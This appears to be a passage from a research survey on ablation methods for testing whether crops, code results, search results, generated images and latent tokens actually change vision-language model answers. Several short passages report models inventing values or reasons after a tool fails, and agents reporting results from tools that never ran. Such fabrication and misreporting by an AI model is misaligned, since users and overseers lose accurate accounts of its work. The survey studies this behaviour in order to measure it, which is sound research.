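Wang and colleagues got stable results over four sets of runs. VEG averaged 0.194 (standard deviation 0.018) for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 (standard deviation 0.004) for Mini-o3. For questions without answer options, they replaced the gap with the average log-probability of the words in the correct answer. On VisualProbe, this version also showed a large separation between correct and incorrect runs for Qwen3-VL-8B and little for DeepEyes, though the scores varied widely between calls.

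### Crops that arrive after the model is sure

A crop may do little because the model had already settled on the answer. Wang and colleagues describe a call as saturated if the gap was above 0.95 before it. On V*, 64 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls were saturated. The saturated calls had an average VEG of about zero, while the other 36 percent averaged 0.55. The unsaturated calls therefore contribute 0.198 (0.36 × 0.55) to the model's average VEG, which is essentially all of it.

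Saturation doesn't explain DeepEyes's low score, since only 37 percent of its calls were saturated and the others averaged just 0.10. Crops have little effect on Qwen3-VL-8B mainly when its answer is already near certain, but on DeepEyes even when its answer is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues attribute the near-zero VEG of saturated calls to a ceiling, because a real crop can raise a gap of 0.95 by at most 0.05. But random crops could still have lowered the model's confidence, which would have made VEG large. The near-zero value therefore also suggests that irrelevant crops didn't lower the model's confidence much.

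A model that is certain of a wrong answer does not count as saturated under this definition, so applying it requires an answer key. Researchers can use it to study benchmark runs, but a developer who wants to skip unnecessary calls in ordinary use would need a measure of confidence that works without an answer key.

### Which runs carry the accuracy gain

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort every run into one of four groups:

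- *No call.* The model never uses the tool.
- *Calling Without Looking.* The model is saturated before its first call, or none of its calls has a VEG of at least 0.01.
- *Looking Without Planning.* At least one crop helps, but the model keeps calling after it becomes saturated or reaches the call limit.
- *Calibrated.* At least one crop helps, and the model stops in time.

A group's contribution to the tool's overall effect is its share of runs multiplied by its average gain over answering without the tool. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, the Calibrated group contains 20.9 percent of runs and gains 36.2 points, so it contributes 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. That is more than the net gain of 6.9, because the other three groups each lost a little. The table shows each group's share of runs, with its contribution in points in brackets:

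| Model | No call | Calling Without Looking | Calibrated | Looking Without Planning | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 24.1% (+3.5) | 4.2% (−0.9) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 20.9% (+7.6) | 3.1% (−0.1) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 45.0% (+3.3) | 9.9% (+0.6) | +5.5 |

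Wang and colleagues conclude that a minority of well-calibrated runs accounts for most of the gain. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B support this conclusion well. These runs contributed between 7.4 and 7.8 points as the researchers varied the saturation threshold from 0.80 to 0.99. On HR-Bench 4K, 10.1 percent of the model's runs were Calibrated, and they contributed 4.4 of the 5.0 points gained.

The pattern is much weaker for Mini-o3. Its Calibrated runs gained 7.3 points on average, compared with 5.5 for its Calling Without Looking runs and 5.9 for its Looking Without Planning runs. The Calibrated group contributes the most, mainly because it is the largest.

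Part of the concentration also follows from the definitions. A run can be Calibrated only if the model was not yet sure of the correct answer before its first call, and such questions have the most room for improvement. The decomposition shows where the gain is, but it is not independent proof that the crops produced it.

The name "Calling Without Looking" is also misleading for some runs. If a model's only crop has a VEG of −0.5, the crop strongly affected the answer, but the run still falls in this group because no call reached +0.01. This probably happened often when Qwen3-VL-8B answered incorrectly, since even the best crop in those runs had an average VEG of −0.43. Anyone who reuses the classification should put harmful crops in a separate group.

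The written thoughts provide some independent support for the groups. The final answer already appeared in the thought before the call in about 58 percent of Calling Without Looking runs, compared with about 28 percent of Calibrated runs.

### Removing the returned images

A simpler test is to remove the crops altogether. Yang, Zhu and Huang (2026), in *Position: Your VLM May Not Be Thinking with Interleaved Images*, argue that images inserted during reasoning play no significant role in the success of recent models, and that the gains come mainly from better language generation. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Once Is Enough*, reproduce their results for three models on eight benchmarks. These are the scores on the three benchmarks with large photographs:

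| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point | 76.4 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| DeepEyes | 84.3 | 72.8 | 69.3 |
| DeepEyes without inserted images | 84.3 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 85.3 | 72.5 | 68.9 |
| Pixel-Reasoner without inserted images | 83.8 | 72.5 | 67.9 |
| Thyme | 83.8 | 78.3 | 72.3 |
| Thyme without inserted images | 83.2 | 78.5 | 72.4 |

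With the images removed, DeepEyes kept all of its 7.9-point advantage over its starting point on V*, and Pixel-Reasoner kept 7.4 of its 8.9 points. Removing the images lowered the score in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, raised it in 7 and left it unchanged in 6. The largest loss was 1.5 points.

This agrees with the other audits and avoids a problem with corrupted crops, since a missing image can't mislead a model. But these are the same three models that barely reacted to random crops in Wang and colleagues' live test. The table doesn't include Mini-o3 or any Qwen3-VL model, so it doesn't support the same conclusion about models that do respond to their crops.

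Mao and colleagues also show that a model can fail to use details it picked up on its first look at a photograph. Their method finds the image tokens most relevant to the question at an intermediate layer, condenses the others into summaries, and passes both to the later layers. It requires no training and no new image. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised accuracy by 9.9 points on V* and 5.5 on HR-Bench 8K. A crop may therefore help partly by drawing attention to information the model already has, in which case the crop would be useful but another method could replace it.

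### What training with a crop tool changes

If the returned images add so little, training must improve these models in some other way. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a crop tool and tested 21 checkpoints of each, with and without the tool. The change in accuracy with the tool splits into two parts:

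change with tool = change without tool + change in the tool's advantage

They compare the sizes of the two parts over all of training. The tool's advantage accounted for 30 percent of the total movement in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B. These figures ignore direction, so they are not shares of the improvement. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which had learned to crop before this training, the tool's advantage shrank because accuracy without the tool rose faster than accuracy with it.

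A control experiment by Ma and colleagues supports the view that most of the learning did not depend on crops. They repeated both the training and the testing without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.4 percent after training without the tool and 63.6 percent after training with it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.8 and 68.1 percent, respectively.

To find out what happened to the tool's advantage, they sorted the questions whose result differed with and without the tool:

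| Result | Model called the tool | Model did not call it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the tool, right with it | Call gain | Schema gain |
| Right without the tool, wrong with it | Call harm | Schema harm |

The schema, the tool's description in the prompt, can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool. During training, harm fell steadily in both models. Call gain rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but declined throughout in Qwen3-VL-8B. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because as a model solves more questions without the tool, fewer are left for the tool to correct. But the tool also became little better at correcting the questions that remained. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to avoid being harmed by the tool rather than to use it well.

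Leaving the tool's schema in the prompt can also distort the comparison between tool and no tool. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 61.2 percent across six benchmarks with the tool and 53.0 percent with no tool in the prompt. When Ma and colleagues described the tool in the prompt but blocked its use, the average fell to 40.0 percent. Measured against this blocked condition, the tool would seem to add 21.2 points instead of 8.2.

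Ma and colleagues also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and also got wrong with it. The model did not call the tool on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. The model did call the tool on the other 99 questions. The crop was wrong in 52 cases, and in 10 it was right but the target was still hard to make out. In the remaining 37, the crop clearly showed the answer, but the model still got it wrong.

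The redundant crops on V* didn't affect the answer because the model already had it from another source. With those 37 crops, the model may instead have received new evidence and failed to use it. An accuracy test with replaced crops can't distinguish the two cases, because an answer that stays wrong also looks like no effect.

When a crop call corrected an answer, human reviewers and Gemini 3 Pro both judged the tool use consistent with human reasoning in 93 percent of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B and 63 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

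### When crops matter

A model still needs crops when the first encoding of the photograph has lost the necessary detail. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method.

*VisualNeedle* consists of 300 questions chosen to meet this condition, about crowded streets, shelves, documents and maps. In 99 percent of them, the relevant region covers no more than 1 percent of the image. No model scored above 10 percent from the question alone, or above 18 percent from a single look at the image. Crops made a large difference to some models:

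| Model | Without crops | With crops | Calls per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 56.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 31.2% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 8.3% | 11.4% | 1.6 |

For comparison, a majority vote among three people was right 63 percent of the time. The black-crop test suggests that the strong scores depended on what the crops showed, not just on calling the tool. It also shows that researchers can audit a commercial model this way if they supply the tool themselves, although VEG requires probabilities that such models may not provide.

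The contrast with V* comes partly from how many answers are left to correct. Mini-o3 gained 5.5 points on V* and 21.3 on VisualProbe, which makes the tool look four times as useful on VisualProbe. But it had far more errors to correct there, since it scored 33.7 percent without the tool, against 82.3 percent on V*. The formulas for necessity and sufficiency separate the two effects, if the tool rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one:

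| Mini-o3 | Without tool | With tool | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V* | 82.3% | 87.8% | 6% | 31% |
| VisualProbe | 33.7% | 55.0% | 39% | 32% |

The tool corrected about the same share of Mini-o3's errors on both benchmarks, but the benchmarks differed in how many of the model's correct answers needed the tool. Sufficiency was lower on the other three benchmarks, between 17 and 26 percent, so the tool's ability to correct errors varies. Still, a small gain on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that a model can't use its crops.

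The number of calls is no better a guide to how much the crops help. On *VisualNeedle*, GPT-5.4 made three times as many calls as Gemini 3.1 Pro and gained less than half as much. A model has to find the right region as well as look closely, and repeatedly zooming in on the wrong place makes the trace longer without adding evidence.

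## Testing the results of code and other tools

A zoom request contains little more than a position and a label, but a call to a code tool can contain most of a solution. If a model has to find the percentage growth between two bars on a chart, its program may include both values and the formula, so the output adds only the arithmetic. It is therefore worth testing the call (the code or query the model writes) separately from the result (what the tool returns).

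### Blanking one and keeping the other

The experimenter records a run and edits copies of its trace:

| | Result kept | Result blanked |
|---|---|---|
| **Call kept** | The original run | What the model can do with its own code |
| **Call removed** | What the model can do with the output | What the model can do with neither |

As with crops, the model should write everything after the edit afresh, so that old thoughts can't leak the result.

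If a tool's result is left blank without explanation, the model may invent one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) forced models to call tools that returned nothing usable. In 14.10 percent of responses, the model either stated a value that the result could not support or declined to answer and gave a made-up reason. This fell to 0.87 percent when the model first had to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. A short message that the output is unavailable avoids some of this fabrication, and the model can still try to work out the answer another way.

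### Two agents that write code to examine images

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies both edits to Thyme and to DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that writes Python code. In one example, again a question about a glove's material, the agent's code reloads the photograph and displays it without cropping or enlarging it, so the result contains nothing new.

They compared five settings on 15 benchmarks of real-world images, text in images, charts, and maths and logic problems:

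| Setting | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Tool-Enabled Agent | Runs as released, with its tools |
| Tool-Free Agent | The same model, with instructions to reason in text and write no code |
| Pure-Text Reasoner | A separate model, trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2 but without tool calls |
| Tool Format Only | Answers from a trace that keeps the call but has an empty placeholder for the result |
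| Tool Result Only | Answers from a trace that keeps the result but not the call |

Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2 percent were also solved in at least one of the two settings without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0 percent. These figures are higher because a problem counts if either setting solves it. With the Tool-Free Agent alone, the benchmark results give about 85 percent for DeepEyesV2 and 91 percent for Thyme.

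The overlap between the problems solved with and without tools also varies by benchmark. On MathVision, a set of difficult maths problems with pictures, 25.7 percent of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved were solved in neither setting without tools. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the figure was 0.7 percent.

Thyme had tools available in the Tool-Enabled setting but rarely called them. It solved about 16,900 problems in that setting but called a tool on only 804 questions, so at least 95 percent of the problems it solved involved no call. We can therefore learn little from the 96.0 percent overlap about what its tool calls contributed.

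When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, 9.3 percent of runs went from wrong to right compared with the Tool-Free Agent and 9.4 percent went from right to wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Thyme's calls on maths and logic problems look more useful. There were only 123, but the percentages imply that 27 answers went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. The settings with and without tools also had different instructions, which may explain some of the improvement.

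### Whether the answer follows the call or the result

Guo and colleagues then measured how often each edited trace led to the same outcome as the original run, with both answers right or both wrong. The table gives these agreement rates in percent:

| Task | DeepEyesV2, tool-free | DeepEyesV2, call only | DeepEyesV2, result only | Thyme, tool-free | Thyme, call only | Thyme, result only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
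| Real-world images | 82.9 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 92.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Text in images | 90.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| Charts | 83.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Maths and logic | 76.8 | 82.9 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 89.6 |

DeepEyesV2's answers depend more on its tool call than on the tool's result. On real-world images, keeping only the result preserved its pattern of right and wrong answers no better than removing the tool. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, its accuracy fell from 88.1 percent in the original runs to 87.1 percent with the call alone, but to 80.2 percent with the result alone.

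This fits the idea that the code contains most of the working. But the model would not normally see a result with no call before it, so some of the loss may come from disruption. The results did matter on MathVerse, where blanking them lowered DeepEyesV2's accuracy from 52.2 to 48.0 percent.

Guo and colleagues conclude that Thyme follows the result more, but its two figures are nearly equal on real-world images, and its samples are small. Thyme called a tool on 255 real-world questions, 410 questions about text in images and only 16 about charts. On charts, the average disagreement when only the result was edited was 3.7 percent, which means more than a hundred changed outcomes, far more than 16 edited traces could produce. Most of the changes must have come from questions where Thyme made no tool call, presumably because the model's answers vary between runs. Without a rerun of the unedited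 agent, the small differences for Thyme can't show whether it follows the call or the result.

### Why "also solvable without the tool" does not mean idle

If a model solves the same problems with and without a tool, it can reach the answers without the tool, but it may not have done so when it had the tool. Similarly, someone who can multiply 37 by 48 on paper may still use a calculator and copy down the result. The calculator wasn't necessary, but it determined the answer, and a faulty one would have led to a wrong answer.

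An experimenter can find out which route the model took by falsifying the tool's result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this with 14 models and three tools: web search, a second model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. They changed only the part of the result that was relevant to the answer. For code, they multiplied or divided each printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

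Their adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same share for questions that the model could answer correctly without the tool, judged by a majority of three attempts:

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

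The override rate directly measures how often a model follows the tool's result on problems it could solve alone, which Guo and colleagues' overlap leaves open. GPT-OSS-120B solved 89.3 percent of the arithmetic problems without running any code, but it gave the falsified result on 59.2 percent of the problems it could solve alone. Counting solved problems would have made the tool look redundant. Models differ greatly, since Muse Glimmer-30B had an override rate of only 4.7 percent on the same task.

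Stronger models also followed false search results. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false answers, with override rates of 33.3 to 40.0 percent. Trusting a search over memory can be sensible when facts change, but some errors concerned fixed facts. All 14 models in the main test could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after receiving a falsified search result.

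A result with a low adoption rate can still affect the reasoning, because a model may read it, notice the error and recalculate. Yang and colleagues found that nearly every model ran more code when the output was false. But noticing that a result was false did not always stop a model from adopting it. When Qwen3-235B-Thinking adopted a false code result, its reasoning contained a mention of a conflict in 96.0 percent of cases and the correct value in 64.2 percent.

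The source of the information also mattered for code. Across six models, the adoption rate for false numbers was 40.2 percent when a code tool returned them but 1.8 percent when the user supplied the same output. For search results, the rates were 75.4 and 77.4 percent. The conditions also differed in whether the model could use a tool and how the conversation proceeded, so the source alone may not explain the gap for code. Still, experimenters can't assume that a model will treat tool output pasted into the question the same way as output returned by the tool.

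### Falsifying a search or its query

A search has more stages than a calculation. The engine lists a page, the agent decides whether to open it, and the agent reads the contents only if it does. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests these stages separately. In one condition, the page with the answer comes first in the list, but the agent still has to open it. In another, the agent receives the decisive passage at the start. If only the second condition helps, the agent can use the evidence but doesn't open the page that contains it.

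Other experiments change one document at a time. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes a single document from a list of ten and replays the search from that point, with everything earlier unchanged. Any difference then comes from the missing document, provided the agent would otherwise repeat its steps exactly. *DRNOISE* (2026) leaves the true records in place and adds one plausible document that states a wrong answer. The agent can still find the right answer, so this tests whether it compares sources before it stops.

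The added text can also be true. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) supplies true evidence about a slightly different question and finds that agents sometimes answer that question instead. This avoids introducing an artificial error into the source, but it tests both whether the model uses the evidence and whether it matches the evidence to the question.

An experimenter can also alter the call and let the tool return a genuine result. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted the first call after the model had written it and changed one detail, for example replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. Over 1,085 paired runs, the error rate rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. This increase is hard to interpret as an effect on the answer alone, because a run also counted as an error if the agent never repeated the call with the right details.

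### When the answer depends on running the code

The tools in Guo and colleagues' study added little on most questions because the models could already solve them. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a task that becomes too long to do in words. A hidden formula combines many logical terms. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output, and has to find the next term from 220 possibilities. It must calculate what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel that out. The prompt contains all the necessary information, but the calculation grows with each known term.

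With 255 known terms, two commercial models scored as follows:

| Model | Without code execution | With code execution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sol 5.6 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's runs with code ended in server errors. Even if these runs count as failures, the probability of necessity is about 99 percent, which means that almost none of Sol's correct answers with code would have been correct without it.

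Koplow and colleagues also tested whether running the code mattered or whether writing it was enough. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, first solved a step with 31 known terms by running a program. The researchers left the program and its output in the trace, told each model that it could no longer run code, and gave it new examples for the next step. The model could make one attempt and up to three revisions. Accuracy stayed between 0 and 0.4 percent, about the level of guessing.

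Having a successful program and a chance to reconsider therefore did not replace running the code. The experiment does not blank a result the way Tool Format Only does, because the old output belonged to the previous step and the model needed a new one. But it rules out the explanation that the code helped only by organising the model's thoughts.

### How far the result is from the answer

Even a necessary result has no effect if the model can't get from it to the answer. Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, tested this with five models that accept audio. In one task, a piece of music changes key, and the model has to say whether the new key is major or minor. A tool's report supplies the same fact in four forms, each leaving the model more to work out. The accuracies are for the three open models without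 the audio:

| Steps left to the model | What the report gives | Accuracy |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | That the new key is major | 100% |
| 1 | The name of the new key, such as D major | 57–81% |
| 2 | The chord that leads into the new key | 0–26% |
| 3 | The notes of that chord | 0% |

The questions come in pairs with opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Guessing would score 25 percent, and always answering "major" would score zero.

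A single step lowered scores by up to 43 points, even though it only required the model to recognise that D major is a major key. All three models answered that correctly every time when asked directly, so they knew it but didn't always apply it to the report. Supplying the audio did not fix the failures at higher numbers of steps. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the five models, did much better, scoring 86 percent at two steps and 82 percent at three.

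When Rajesh and colleagues reversed the stated conclusion, all five models followed the false report every time. The same channel can therefore fully determine the answer in one format and contribute almost nothing in another. If an experimenter blanks a list of notes and accuracy stays at zero, the model may have failed to reason from the notes, and a plainer report might have changed every answer.

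Something similar happens when models predict what a program will do. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) gave models correct results for calculations they had got wrong. Gemini 2.5's errors fell from 82 to 36 and GPT-4o mini's from 71 to 32. Some errors remained because the model failed to incorporate the correct result into its reasoning.

### Tools that confirm an answer

In text-only reasoning, a model often solves a problem first and then runs code to check it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confirmatory tool use. In one of its examples, Qwen3-235B-Thinking works out in words the odds of winning a lottery's grand prize and reaches the requested sum, 116. It then writes a Python program that repeats the calculation and prints 116.

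On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote an answer or final value before calling Python in 81 percent of runs. These runs used 1.77 times as much computation as those without the pattern. The model may have been at least partly following instructions, since Su and colleagues' published sample prompt for another benchmark requires the model to verify all calculations with Python.

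They did not change any of the results, so the 81 percent shows when the answer first appeared, not whether the output could have altered it. If a check agrees with the model's answer, blanking its output would have no effect, but falsifying it might have a large one, because a result that contradicts the answer may overturn it. Both tests are needed to distinguish a useless check from one that had nothing to correct.

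### A test plan for one agent

Consider an agent that reads charts and can run Python. Asked how much sales grew between two years, it reads the bars as 40 and 50 and writes a program that divides 50 by 40. The output is 1.25, so the answer is 25 percent. The experimenter saves the trace after the call and continues it under several conditions:

| Condition | Call | Result | What the comparison tests |
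|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, run several times | Kept | 1.25 | How often the answer changes without any edit |
| Blank result | Kept | A message that the output is unavailable | Whether the model needs the output once it has written the code |
| False result | Kept | 1.35 | Whether the answer moves to 35 percent |
| Stated conclusion | Kept | "Sales grew by 25 percent" | Whether the model has trouble interpreting the raw output |
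| Result alone | Removed | 1.25 | Whether the output is enough without the code |
| Neither | Removed | Removed | Whether the code helps even without its output |

The experimenter should also record the answer the model favours just before the result arrives. If that answer is already 25 percent, the call only confirms it. The false number should have the right sign and a plausible size, since an absurd one mainly tests whether the model spots errors. It should also lead to a specific wrong answer, here 35 percent.

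The blank and false results are most informative together:

| Blank result | False result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays right | Answer follows the false number | The model could do without the output but relies on it when it is there |
| Answer stays right | Answer stays right | The output is idle, or the model noticed the error and recalculated |
| Answer becomes wrong | Answer follows the false number | The output carries the answer |
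| Answer becomes wrong | Answer stays right | The blank disrupted the run, or the false number prompted the model to recalculate |

In the second case, extra calls or a mention of the conflict would suggest that the model read the output. With 200 questions, an adoption rate near 35 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish GPT-OSS-120B from Muse Glimmer but not two similar models.

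The instructions and the list of tools should stay the same in all these conditions because, as with the zoom tool, merely listing a tool can change the answer. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) added text-based tools to an agent that operates a computer through screenshots. On tasks in the image editor GIMP, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct never called them, but its accuracy fell from 57.7 to 34.6 percent. Some of that drop may be variation between runs.

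The experimenter should check the tool's own log to confirm that each call ran. In Gurram's tests, some agents wrote a call and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. Depending on the model, in up to 42.5 percent of traces the agent reported results from tools that had never run.

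## Testing generated images and latent visual tokens

Generated images and latent visual tokens come from the model itself, so unlike a crop or a tool result, they can't add new evidence about a scene. They can only put information the model already has into a form that is easier to use, as a sketch does for someone solving a geometry problem.

### How a model draws a picture while reasoning

A unified model can both write text and generate images. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) describes such a model's reasoning as a loop in which it thinks, plans a drawing, draws it, and examines the result before writing more.

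*Oddin* (2026) describes how one such model, SenseNova-U1.5, works. It has two branches that share attention: one reads the whole sequence and writes text, and the other makes pictures. When the text branch produces a special image token, the picture branch takes over. Many unified models generate images by flow matching, which turns random noise into an image step by step. The finished picture joins the sequence, and the text branch may or may not use it when writing later text.

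*ThinkMorph* taught this kind of reasoning to Bagel, a unified model with 7 billion parameters. The training traces covered four tasks: reordering a scrambled picture, finding a path through a maze, drawing a box around an object, and highlighting part of a chart. In the maze task, the model describes the map, draws the route in red, and then lists the moves.

### Comparing models trained with and without pictures

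To find out when drawing helps, the same paper trained three versions of Bagel: one to reason in text, one in pictures, and one in both. The table shows their accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Text only | Pictures only | Text and pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VSP (mazes) | 49.17 | 85.50 | 86.67 |
| VisPuzzle (scrambled pictures) | 63.50 | 61.25 | 73.75 |
| V* | 56.02 | 58.63 | 63.87 |
| MMVP (fine visual detail) | 76.33 | 73.00 | 82.66 |
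| ChartQA | 81.66 | 73.08 | 79.78 |

Reasoning in both text and visuals scored 6.33 points higher than reasoning in text alone on MMVP, which includes questions such as which way a duck's beak points. It scored 1.88 points lower on ChartQA. According to the paper, this is because the reasoning text for chart questions already names the relevant bars and their values, so highlighting them adds nothing.

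These differences don't measure how a drawn picture affects the answer in a particular run, because each column comes from a separately trained model. The versions also learned from different text, since GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions for the text-only version. And a model that has practised drawing boxes around objects may get better at finding them, even on questions where its drawing has no effect on the answer.

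Training with intermediate images can help a model that never generates images. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, trained a teacher model on traces with intermediate images, then trained a student to match the teacher's predictions without those images. Neither model had intermediate images during testing. On four kinds of puzzle, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 57.6 percent, the teacher 61.2 and the student 75.5. The student also learned from correct written solutions, so the gain can't be attributed to the images alone. In one answer, the student referred to a "zoomed-in view", although it had only the original image.

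*ThinkMorph* also includes a comparison within a single model. A version trained only on traces with pictures still answered 5.3 percent of MMVP questions without drawing anything. It got 81.25 percent of these right, against 73.96 percent when it had to draw. This comparison avoids the problem of separate training, but the first figure is based on only about 16 of MMVP's 300 questions. The model also chose when to skip drawing, so these may be the questions where a picture was least likely to help.

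### Replacing a drawn picture with a correct one

If drawing doesn't improve an answer, the picture may be wrong, or the model may be unable to use it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkMorph-SSL*, separated these explanations by giving Bagel a correct picture in place of its own, as if the model had drawn it. They ran this test before giving Bagel any extra training:

| Condition | V* | MMSI (several views of a scene) | 500 spatial questions |
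|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text only | 61.26% | 29.00% | 47.40% |
| Forced to draw | 61.26% | 27.20% | 41.20% |
| Forced to draw, then given the correct picture | – | – | 42.00% |

The model answered 31 fewer of the 500 spatial questions correctly when it was forced to draw, and giving it the correct picture recovered only four. Poor drawing therefore explains little of the loss. The model made almost no use of a good picture, and the requirement to draw seems to have disrupted its reasoning.

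Yang and colleagues found a similar presence effect. Inserting pictures into the reasoning made their model worse at predicting the next words of a correct solution, especially at later steps. Irrelevant pictures, such as a plain grey background, made its predictions even worse.

Gu and colleagues then trained Bagel in two stages, first to restore damaged images and describe the results, then to draw pictures that help answer questions. The trained model averaged 17.92 points higher on four hard spatial benchmarks than the original model did when reasoning in text. But the original model scored 11.02 points higher when it answered immediately than when it reasoned in text, partly because many of its longer runs ended without an answer. The gain over its immediate answers was therefore 6.90 points.

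To test whether the trained model used its pictures, Gu and colleagues ran it eight times on each of 150 questions and compared runs with and without a picture on the questions where it drew in only some runs. On questions from the training set, it was right in 69.4 percent of runs with a picture and 32.2 percent without. On MMSI, the figures were 31.3 and 18.5 percent. They also had a judge flag serious defects in the pictures without seeing the final answers. On MMSI, the error rate was 67.8 percent when the picture had a flagged defect and 47.4 percent when it didn't.

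These results are suggestive but observational. As Gu and colleagues acknowledge, higher accuracy in runs with a picture doesn't show that the picture caused it. A run may fail to produce a picture because the reasoning has already gone wrong. In one run, the model drew a panorama that left out a desk and its monitors and showed the sofa twice, then answered "front right" when the correct answer was directly in front. The panorama may have misled it, or both mistakes may have come from the same misreading of the photographs.

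An experimenter could settle this by saving the trained model's runs just after it plans a drawing, then continuing each run with the model's own picture, a correct one, or a picture of the same kind from another question. Gu and colleagues tried the correct picture only on the untrained model, so the effect of the content of the trained model's drawings remains unmeasured. This is also a practical problem. *Model Guides You How to Draw* (2026) points out that existing methods for unified models don't check whether a generated image will help later reasoning, so a misleading image can spread its error through the rest of the trace.

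### How latent visual tokens work

Generating images is also slow, and it accounted for nearly all of the computation in the trained ThinkMorph-SSL model. Latent visual tokens are meant to give a model some of the benefit of an intermediate picture without generating one.

At each step, a language model computes a vector called a hidden state, which it normally uses to choose the next token. In latent mode, the model skips that choice and feeds the hidden state back in as its next input. Latent mode begins when the model writes a start marker and typically lasts 6 to 12 steps. The system then adds an end marker, and the model returns to writing text.

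The training data pairs each question with a helper image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the photograph. A visual encoder converts this image into vectors, and averaging reduces them to the required number. The results are the "oracle" latents, the ones the model should learn to produce. Viveiros and colleagues summarise the training objective as:

loss = text loss + γ × average distance between generated and oracle latents

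The text loss is low when the model gives high probability to the correct words, and γ sets the weight of the latent loss. In a later stage, many systems drop the second term and switch to reinforcement learning.

Viveiros and colleagues studied four systems that differ mainly in their oracle latents. LanteRn encodes the crop by itself. LVR encodes the whole photograph and keeps the vectors for the relevant region. ILVR produces several blocks of latents and takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the model. Monet takes its targets from the hidden states of a teacher model that receives the helper image.

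### Replacing the latents in four systems

The table shows how Viveiros and colleagues' four replacements, described earlier, and the oracle latents affected accuracy (in percent) on VisCoT. VisCoT is a set of questions with marked image regions, and three of the systems were trained on it. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example traces, and RL is further reinforcement learning.

| System | Own latents | Oracle | Unrelated image | Noise | Zeros | Skipped |
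|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ILVR | 62 | 63 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| LVR | 73 | 77 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| LanteRn SFT | 78 | 79 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn RL | 83 | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Monet SFT | 76 | 77 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 |
| Monet RL | 83 | 86 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 |

With oracle latents, LVR improved by four points and Monet RL by three. But LVR did even better with no latents, and Monet RL did nearly as well with zeros. Without those comparisons, an experimenter might have credited the improvement to the visual content of the oracle latents.

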